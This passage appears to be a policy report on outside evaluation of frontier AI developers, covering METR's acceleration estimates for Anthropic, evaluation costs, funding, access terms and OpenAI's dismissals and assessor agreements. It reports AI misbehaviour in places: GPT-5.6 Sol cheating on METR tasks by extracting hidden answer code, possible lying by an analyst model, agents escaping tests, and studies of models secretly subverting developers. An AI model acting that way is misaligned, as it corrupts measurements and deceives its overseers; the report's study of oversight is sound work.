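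Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks were also becoming saturated.

| Measure | Result | Main reason for doubt |
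|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 times the earlier pace, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Relies partly on evidence that the public can't see |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions |
| The index with every developer's models | 1.4 times | Two possible explanations for the gap |
| Indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times | One indicator among several |
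| Staff's own estimates of their productivity, October | About 12 times | Informal polls about personal work |

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. On a simple reading, if AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly" in the second condition.

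The staff's estimate of 12 came from emoji polls on the messaging service Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. One researcher gave a more informative account in an interview, and said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried far more of them.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

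### Can a 12-fold gain produce a doubling?

Researchers feel 12 times as productive, while the models improve only twice as fast. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted material, argues that the two figures could be consistent.

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more computing. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to provide all the extra progress. For example, if each had provided half the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

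Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing to run their experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model (Cobb-Douglas) in which the two matter equally. The rate of discovery depends on the square root of the researchers' labor, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. The easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so the gain in labor has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates a gain of perhaps 10 times, close to what the staff reported.

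The match is interesting but not strong evidence. Cotra says the figure is very uncertain and could be substantially higher or lower. If experiments need more computing than the model assumes, researchers would have to gain even more to double the pace of progress. The staff may also have exaggerated, as METR suspects people do in surveys.

Her calculation does show that Anthropic's threshold is high. AI may already be making researchers several times as productive by the time the overall pace has doubled, so a company that waits for a clear doubling before strengthening its safeguards may start late.

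### Whether Anthropic had crossed the line

METR judged that the risk from the mid-July models was low and that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. These judgements are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which should come before the danger does.

Cotra went further and concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in its S-1 (the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

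If the models have crossed the threshold, Anthropic must have stronger safeguards in place. Rodriguez describes plans to make the models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in Anthropic's own AI development. A risk report covering such a model also needs outside review if it contains significant redactions.

Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require a halt. Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on its competitors' models and safeguards, so it would need to know how fast those competitors are advancing. METR studied only Anthropic, where the fastest progress was in models the public had never seen. If competitors also keep their best models private, Anthropic will struggle to find the evidence that would trigger the promised delay.

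METR's findings still give skeptics some reason to reconsider. Its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, who also notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outside evaluators with good access changed their minds and corrected a public report that had understated the pace, but they couldn't measure the pace precisely enough to say whether it was above or below 2.

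Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day METR published. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, where it stood against its policy, and new steps on safety and security.

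Anthropic's November pause in releasing new advanced models doesn't necessarily slow its research, because staff can keep using models that the public never gets.

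## What outside evaluation takes in money, people, computing and time

METR's investigation at Anthropic took about 11 weeks, as KSL reports, and covered one company and one kind of risk. Testing every strong model for every serious danger would take far more work.

The resources an outside evaluation needs depend mainly on how hard the tests are. A set of virology questions costs little to run once it is written. A test in which a model spends days attacking real software needs expensive tasks, experts to show how long a person would take, a lot of computing, and people who can work out what the model did.

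### The parts of the bill

Someone has to build the test tasks first. When the funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals for capability tests and related research in early 2025, it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, each lasting six months to two years. It wanted tests that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, because models quickly master easier ones. The best models scored under 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it came out. By the time Open Philanthropy invited proposals, OpenAI was reporting 25% for its model o3.

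Evaluators also have to buy material for some cyber tests. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the commercial evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular cyber test. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. These are called zero-days because the software's maker has had no days to fix them.

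Canal says a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, and each would lose much of its value for testing once somebody published or fixed it. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the model could damage systems unrelated to the test.

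Evaluators then need to know how people do on the same tasks. METR had to estimate this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR considers that figure very uncertain. Most of the contestants' time went into ideas that didn't work.

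At the same hourly rate, one expert's attempt at the 24-hour payments task that Marcus discussed would cost $3,600. METR has already tried simulating work with models that can do 200-hour tasks. One human attempt at a task of that length would cost $30,000 and take five working weeks, so human comparisons get slower and more expensive as models improve.

Comparing what people can do with and without a model is hardest in biology, because it may take a trial in a real laboratory. Such a trial could give one group of novices a model and another group only the ordinary internet, then compare how far each gets with the same laboratory work. Besides the laboratory, the organizers would need supervisors, harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, and weeks of the participants' time. Extra money wouldn't speed up cell growth, so a trial could easily take longer than the time between two model releases.

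Running the model can cost more than any of this. In the NanoGPT study, METR tested six models with a limit of $10,000 per run, including the computing for the model's experiments. Ruling out a one-in-fifty success rate on a single task takes 150 straight failures, which would cost $1.5 million at $10,000 a run.

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. He also wrote that the price of running a model at a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, though he wasn't sure this would continue. If it did, a run that costs $10,000 today would cost $11 to $1,100 in a year. He noted that evaluators could save a great deal by waiting, but by then the same ability would also be cheap for anyone who wanted to misuse it.

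After the test runs, someone has to find out what the model did. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided two versions of the model, its raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire, but the model's cheating still spoiled the measurement. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR estimated about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Buying more runs of the same tasks probably wouldn't have settled which figure to use.

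Evaluators also have to pay for security, because they hold things worth stealing. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026 and investigated them with outside consultants. In one, in March, attackers stole a digital key for running public AI models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. An evaluator that has access to unreleased models or stores unpublished test questions could lose much more than a key to public models.

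### Ten days with Opus 5.5

To test Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model. METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of how well the model reasoned about conceptual arguments. It wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

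METR calls this evaluation preliminary. It focused on AI research, so it left out biological weapons, and METR didn't assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold. The 10 days were half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for their lowest level of access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the findings of external testing as consistent with Anthropic's view that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of development. METR finished its 11-week investigation five weeks after the card came out and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled by October.

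These findings are compatible because the longer investigation looked at newer models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains a similar gap. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5, a different model, and METR got a higher figure because it included data on models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR needed access to Anthropic's records to get that data, and couldn't have obtained it by spending a few more days testing Opus 5.5 through an API.

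### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack needed few people but a great deal of computing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and spent an estimated $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free.

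Computing cost several times more than the work of the three people who used it. At $150 an hour, six eight-hour days of work by all three would be worth about $22,000. Even if they had worked full time from the first visit until they published on 26 August, their time would have been worth only about $72,000.

They needed the computing because of the amount of material. On the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. By the third visit they had about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used to communicate. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

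A person would need roughly 50 hours to read a million tokens of ordinary English, so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 people a year. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand.

The agents were fast but unreliable. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a draft figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and could make malicious behavior sound reasonable.

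A more basic problem was that the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they couldn't rule out that it had lied, and they weren't confident they would have noticed.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but they also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI. They are less sure of their findings than they are about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand, so relying on AI for the reading cost money and also left them less certain.

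The extra visits were worth the effort. Until the third visit, the researchers thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' big projects. It was actually part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had been organizing much of the work. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of two days on site, the published report might have included that mistake.

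### How many people can do this work

METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so METR's yearly budget hasn't necessarily grown fivefold. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Those staff now spend their time differently. METR lists nine model evaluations for 2025, some of which covered two models. It did three of these, all on Chinese models, without any company's involvement. For the first nine months of 2026, it lists two evaluations, one of GPT-5.6 Sol and one of Opus 5.5.

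METR is at least as active as before. In the first half of 2026 it produced its risk report on four companies' internal models. For that report it used six benchmarks and set AI agents eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The Hugging Face investigation and the 11 weeks at Anthropic followed. METR thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to study the risk from misaligned models than assessing one model when it is released. Larger jobs like these leave less time for testing each new model.

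In November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. According to Mother Jones, Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Longer placements reduce the number of companies the same people can cover in a year.

Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its growth suggests that investors will pay for evaluation, but testing whether a model can do an accountant's job is very different from testing whether it can help someone build a weapon. EquiStamp and Irregular work on cyber tests. Anthropic has brought in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

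The government institutes in Britain and the United States have avoided some of the cost by using tests built by others. When they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, they used two academic benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for cyber skills, as well as tasks from METR. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. SecureBio's virology questions also save effort, because several developers can use the same set.

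Sharing tests has drawbacks, though. The more people use a set of questions, the more likely it is to leak into a model's training data. Evaluators who all rely on the same few tests will also miss the same problems.

### Delays that money doesn't remove

However much money an evaluator has, it can't start testing until the developer gives it access to the model. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model before its release, down from weeks. An evaluator could hire more people, but ten testers with three days each can't do what three testers could do in ten days, because they have to see what the model does on the first attempts before they can design better ones.

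Usage limits further reduce how much testing evaluators can do in the short time they have. Axios found that researchers often share a single API connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. The investigators at OpenAI had unusually high limits, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute on their first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third.

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, one pass through all of them would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest. Investigators make many passes, because each answer leads to new questions. They also had trouble with OpenAI's cyber filters until OpenAI gave them a version of the model without those filters.

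The supply of experts is also small. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report on what public models can do, lists 11 contributors. All 11 have staff pages at METR and make up more than a fifth of its full-time staff of fewer than 50. Two of them, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, also wrote METR's review of what Anthropic had reported about misalignment. If METR took on another large project, it would probably need some of the same people.

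AI companies want to hire these researchers too. They can offer shares, which a nonprofit can't, and daily access to models that outsiders may see for only ten days. METR has recruited from top PhD programs and moved some of its contractors into full-time jobs. Donations help with salaries, but a new recruit still needs time to learn to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a badly designed test.

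Some of the most useful knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons is classified. An evaluator can't buy security clearances for its staff, because only a government can grant them, after checking each person's background. Evaluators without clearance can test general skills such as laboratory troubleshooting, but they may not know which skills real weapons programs have found hardest.

Tighter security at the companies could slow outside testing further. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that increasing security requirements would make outside access harder. Companies have good reasons for such requirements after a year in which test agents escaped and attackers targeted an evaluator. But working in locked rooms or on supervised laptops takes time from a test that may last only two weeks.

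### What it might cost to test one developer

This illustration uses an imaginary developer that releases four major models a year and an outside evaluator that tests each one in biology, cyberattacks and AI research. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in all three areas. The example is not an estimate of any real company's bill. Some of its numbers come from the projects above and others are guesses.

The evaluator's yearly cost has one part that stays the same however many models the developer releases, and another that grows with every test:

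**Yearly cost = A × (T + H) + Z + R × A × (S + N × (C + D)) + L + F**

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risk areas | 3 | Biology, cyberattacks, AI research |
| T | Building and replacing tasks, per area | $1.5 million | Within the range of Open Philanthropy's grants |
| H | Human comparisons, per area | $450,000 | 50 tasks, three experts on each, 20 hours per expert, $150 an hour |
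| Z | Zero-days for the cyber tests | $750,000 | Ten at $75,000, the middle of Canal's range |
| R | Major releases a year | 4 | Assumption |
| S | Staff, per test | $180,000 | Five people for six weeks at $150 an hour |
| N | Runs, per test | 100 | Ten of the 50 tasks, ten attempts at each |
| C | Computing, per run | $10,000 | METR's upper limit in the NanoGPT study |
| D | Analyzing one transcript with AI | $300 | $400,000 spread over 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI |
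| L | One biology laboratory trial a year | $1 million | Guess |
| F | Secure premises and equipment | $1 million | Guess |

Tasks and human comparisons cost $5.85 million, and zero-days add $750,000. Each test costs $1.21 million, so 12 tests cost about $14.5 million. The laboratory trial and security bring the total to about $23.1 million a year.

More than half of that goes on running the models. The example probably overstates this for biology, where many tests are questions with short answers. But it assumes only ten attempts at each task, which is no more than AISI first made at its 32-step network attack and would miss many rare successes.

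The two assumptions that matter most are the number of attempts and the number of releases. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) gives dates that show how often one developer can release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The gaps average 53 days, or about seven releases a year, not counting Anthropic's other models.

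| Attempts at each task | 4 releases a year | 7 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $14 million | $19 million |
| 10 | $23 million | $34 million |
| 150 | $196 million | $337 million |

The bottom row shows the cost of ruling out a one-in-fifty success rate on every task. An evaluator would normally run cheap tests first instead, and reserve the long series of attempts for the few tasks where a rare success would be most dangerous. Open Philanthropy has suggested research into how well cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones, and the table shows how much money such research could save.

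A large developer could easily afford the $23 million in the middle row. Stepmark's *August 7th Newsletter* reports that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal for computing capacity in Norway, or about $1.7 billion a year. The $23 million would be 1.4% of that yearly cost, and a smaller share of Anthropic's whole computing budget, since it already had other computing before the deal. Even the most expensive case in the table would cost about a fifth as much as a year of the Norwegian contract.

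Smaller developers would find $23 million harder to pay. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line in California's SB 53, it is nearly 5% of revenue, and the company might have no profit to pay it from. A law that required the same tests of everyone would therefore be hardest on the companies trying to catch up.

Even the richest companies would have difficulty finding the people. At $150 an hour, and assuming all the money for building tasks goes to labor, the example requires about 53,000 hours of skilled work a year. That is about 28 people working full time on one developer, more than half the number METR employs.

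Testing four developers separately would take about 111 people. If the four shared one set of tasks and human comparisons, the number would fall to about 50, roughly the size of METR's full-time staff. These counts exclude the people who would run the laboratory trials, guard the premises or manage the organization.

The schedule is also tight. The example allows six weeks of staff time for each test, to prepare, use the model and write up the results. Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 by exactly six weeks, so the same team would have had to start on the second model the day it finished with the first.

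Testing the developer's models every three months, instead of at every release, would ease both problems. The developer could then release seven or more models without pushing the bill above $23 million, and the evaluators could also test models that only the developer's staff use. But a model might come out just after one round of tests and be in public use for nearly three months before the next. The evaluator and developer would need to agree in advance how large a jump in capability would call for an extra test, and the evaluator would need spare staff who could start at short notice.

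## Who pays the evaluators and who controls what they publish

A large developer could easily afford thorough outside testing. But an evaluator that depends on the developer's money has a reason to be lenient, and one that needs the developer's permission to publish may not be able to tell anyone what it found.

### Where the money comes from

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies the organization behind each evaluation in 75 public system cards from AI developers, along with that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outside organizations ran the remaining 166 or so.

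The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some get money from developers they help to evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. In a comparison with what chance alone would produce, the funding was significantly more concentrated. If one of these funders changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose money at once.

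This may be partly because there are so few evaluators to fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as a small number of specialized private organizations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies.

The funding map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss a contract that neither side mentioned. A simple count also gives a short set of questions the same weight as weeks of testing. System cards are a poor guide to work that isn't tied to a release, such as METR's report on four companies' internal models. The 68% therefore shows who supplies the tests that developers cite, but only roughly indicates who does the most demanding work.

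### Five ways to pay

| Method | Example | Who can withdraw the support | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Anthropic pays Accenture | The developer | Toward findings that won't cost the evaluator its next contract |
| Free access and computing | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supply METR | The developer | Toward questions the developer is willing to help answer |
| Philanthropy | Donations to METR and Redwood Research | The donors | Toward the risks that donors worry about |
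| A pooled industry fund | Proposed | Any company, if payment is voluntary | Toward tests that the whole industry finds tolerable |
| Public money | AISI and CAISI | The government | Toward the government's priorities |

The most familiar problem is that evaluators depend on fees from the companies they test. Tech Policy Press cites Enron, the energy company whose collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions, as a warning that financial dependence undermines oversight. Illinois's law partly addresses this by banning audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again next year.

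Disclosure helps readers judge how much a fee might have influenced an evaluation. Epoch AI, which tests models and does paid research for industry, promises to disclose any research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its partners. It also keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so an evaluator can have a financial interest in the industry even when no developer is paying it.

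METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But companies have given it free tokens and access to models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's free credits were worth several times as much as the investigators' time. Donations can pay METR's salaries but can't replace the access that companies give to unreleased models.

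This dependence hasn't stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May 2026 METR published its critical review of Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic still gave it access again in August for a much deeper investigation. That is good evidence about METR and Anthropic, but weaker evidence about companies that are quicker to take offence or evaluators that never got access.

Philanthropic funding keeps developers from controlling an evaluator's budget, but it can be unreliable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, from the newsletter itbb, reports from tax filings that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. These figures may make its position look worse than it was, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year. But an organization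 can't plan many long investigations if it doesn't know when the next grant will come.

Donors can influence findings too. People who give money because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer evaluators who look for signs of one. However, METR doesn't publish only findings that would confirm those fears. For example, it published its judgement that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low.

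Tech Policy Press calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. An evaluator could then criticize one company without losing all its income. Findings that upset all the companies could still threaten its funding, especially if they chose the people who ran the fund. A voluntary fund would also shrink whenever a company left. A legal levy would be harder to escape, and New York is introducing something similar by requiring developers to pay for the state office that administers the RAISE Act.

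If an evaluator is publicly funded, no company can cut its budget, though a new government can. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, compares tests that governments develop themselves with tests from government contractors, grant-funded outsiders and AI companies. It proposes nine criteria for deciding first who is capable of developing a test and then who is suitable. The distinction is useful because an AI company may be very capable but have too great a conflict of interest to be suitable.

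An evaluator's contracts on access and publication matter at least as much as its funding, because changing who pays doesn't settle what the evaluator may see or publish. The British government funds AISI, for example, but AISI still needs companies to cooperate to test their models before release.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators on 15 October 2026. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

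Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact material. Those in the top tier get access similar to an employee's and publication rights like those of the middle tier.

METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

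Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from evaluators. It fears that evaluators who may also work for other companies could leak the architecture. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

The six also work separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work. This should reduce the risk of secrets reaching a rival, but it means fewer people at METR can check the team's findings. Charnock and colleagues had recommended such checks.

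Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. The information stays private, but a company that invites evaluators in to win public trust would probably rather avoid such a complaint.

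Reuters reports that SecureBio, by contrast, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, which are among the most serious dangers in Anthropic's safety framework, and will need Anthropic's approval to publish the review. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

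Anthropic compares its program to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while a bank can't choose its regulator. Experts told Reuters that they were concerned about how this affects the evaluators' independence.

### Accenture's other business

According to Clubic, Anthropic's standard of independence is that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, seems not to meet that standard.

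Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for it directly and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

The two companies have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty's staff might be willing to lose the testing fee over an unwelcome report, but their employer could also lose a partnership that has nothing to do with safety.

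Anthropic can point out that there aren't enough independent nonprofits to do all the work, and Accenture can recruit on a scale that METR can't. Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. These points support hiring Faculty to find flaws that Anthropic can fix, but they do little to show that the public should treat Faculty's verdict as independent.

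### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about being fired from OpenAI the previous week. They said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or when. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability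 to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. He says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no further details. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

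Outsiders can't tell which account is right. An employer may have good legal reasons not to publish the details of an investigation into its staff, and people who lose their jobs don't always know why. But the accounts overlap. Korbak and Balesni say their managers objected to what they had told outsiders, and OpenAI says the issue was sensitive information, though they disagree about whether anyone broke a rule.

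That disagreement could make outside evaluation harder, whoever is right. Wang wrote that the message to the remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what they may tell METR will probably tell it less. California's whistleblower law protects staff who report violations to the attorney general, but probably not those who talk to an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by giving its staff a written list of what they can share.

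The three fired researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. But OpenAI didn't end the relationship, and five weeks after the researchers went public, METR was one of the four organizations it signed agreements with.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Altman promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities for their work (summarized in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity such as using a model internally. Assessors would check whether the evidence held up and whether staff had followed the conditions those cases set. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before the assessors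 published them, and could request redactions.

On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded assessments. The assessors included Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's involvement to speak to staff not on an approved list |
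| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |

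Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, but it can also reward cheating or deception. According to thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and examine saved versions of the model, records of its behavior and warnings from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

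Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This is one of the program's better features. It partly answers Cotra's doubts about auditing, because the claims are specific enough for someone to disprove.

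The rules on interviews are much tighter. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

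Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that colleagues routinely ignore a monitor's warnings. If the engineer isn't on the list, OpenAI will find out about the conversation before it properly begins. An engineer on the list might still hesitate after the October dismissals. If Apollo heard the story anyway and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. It would need other evidence before it could publish the story itself.

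Under its terms for Apollo, OpenAI may "request" that Apollo redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. The word "request" leaves it unclear whether Apollo can refuse. Neither these terms nor Anthropic's for METR appear to provide for an independent person to settle disputes over redactions, so the evaluator's main remedy is to complain in public.

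OpenAI is supplying Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing for their tests. METR doesn't accept payment for its work. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it pays the other three a fee, though readers need to know. Goodfire's position is especially unclear because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to give an impartial assessment of a company that might buy it.

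### Does this meet Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. An employee can talk to colleagues without checking a list. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might find problems that nobody had thought to mention.

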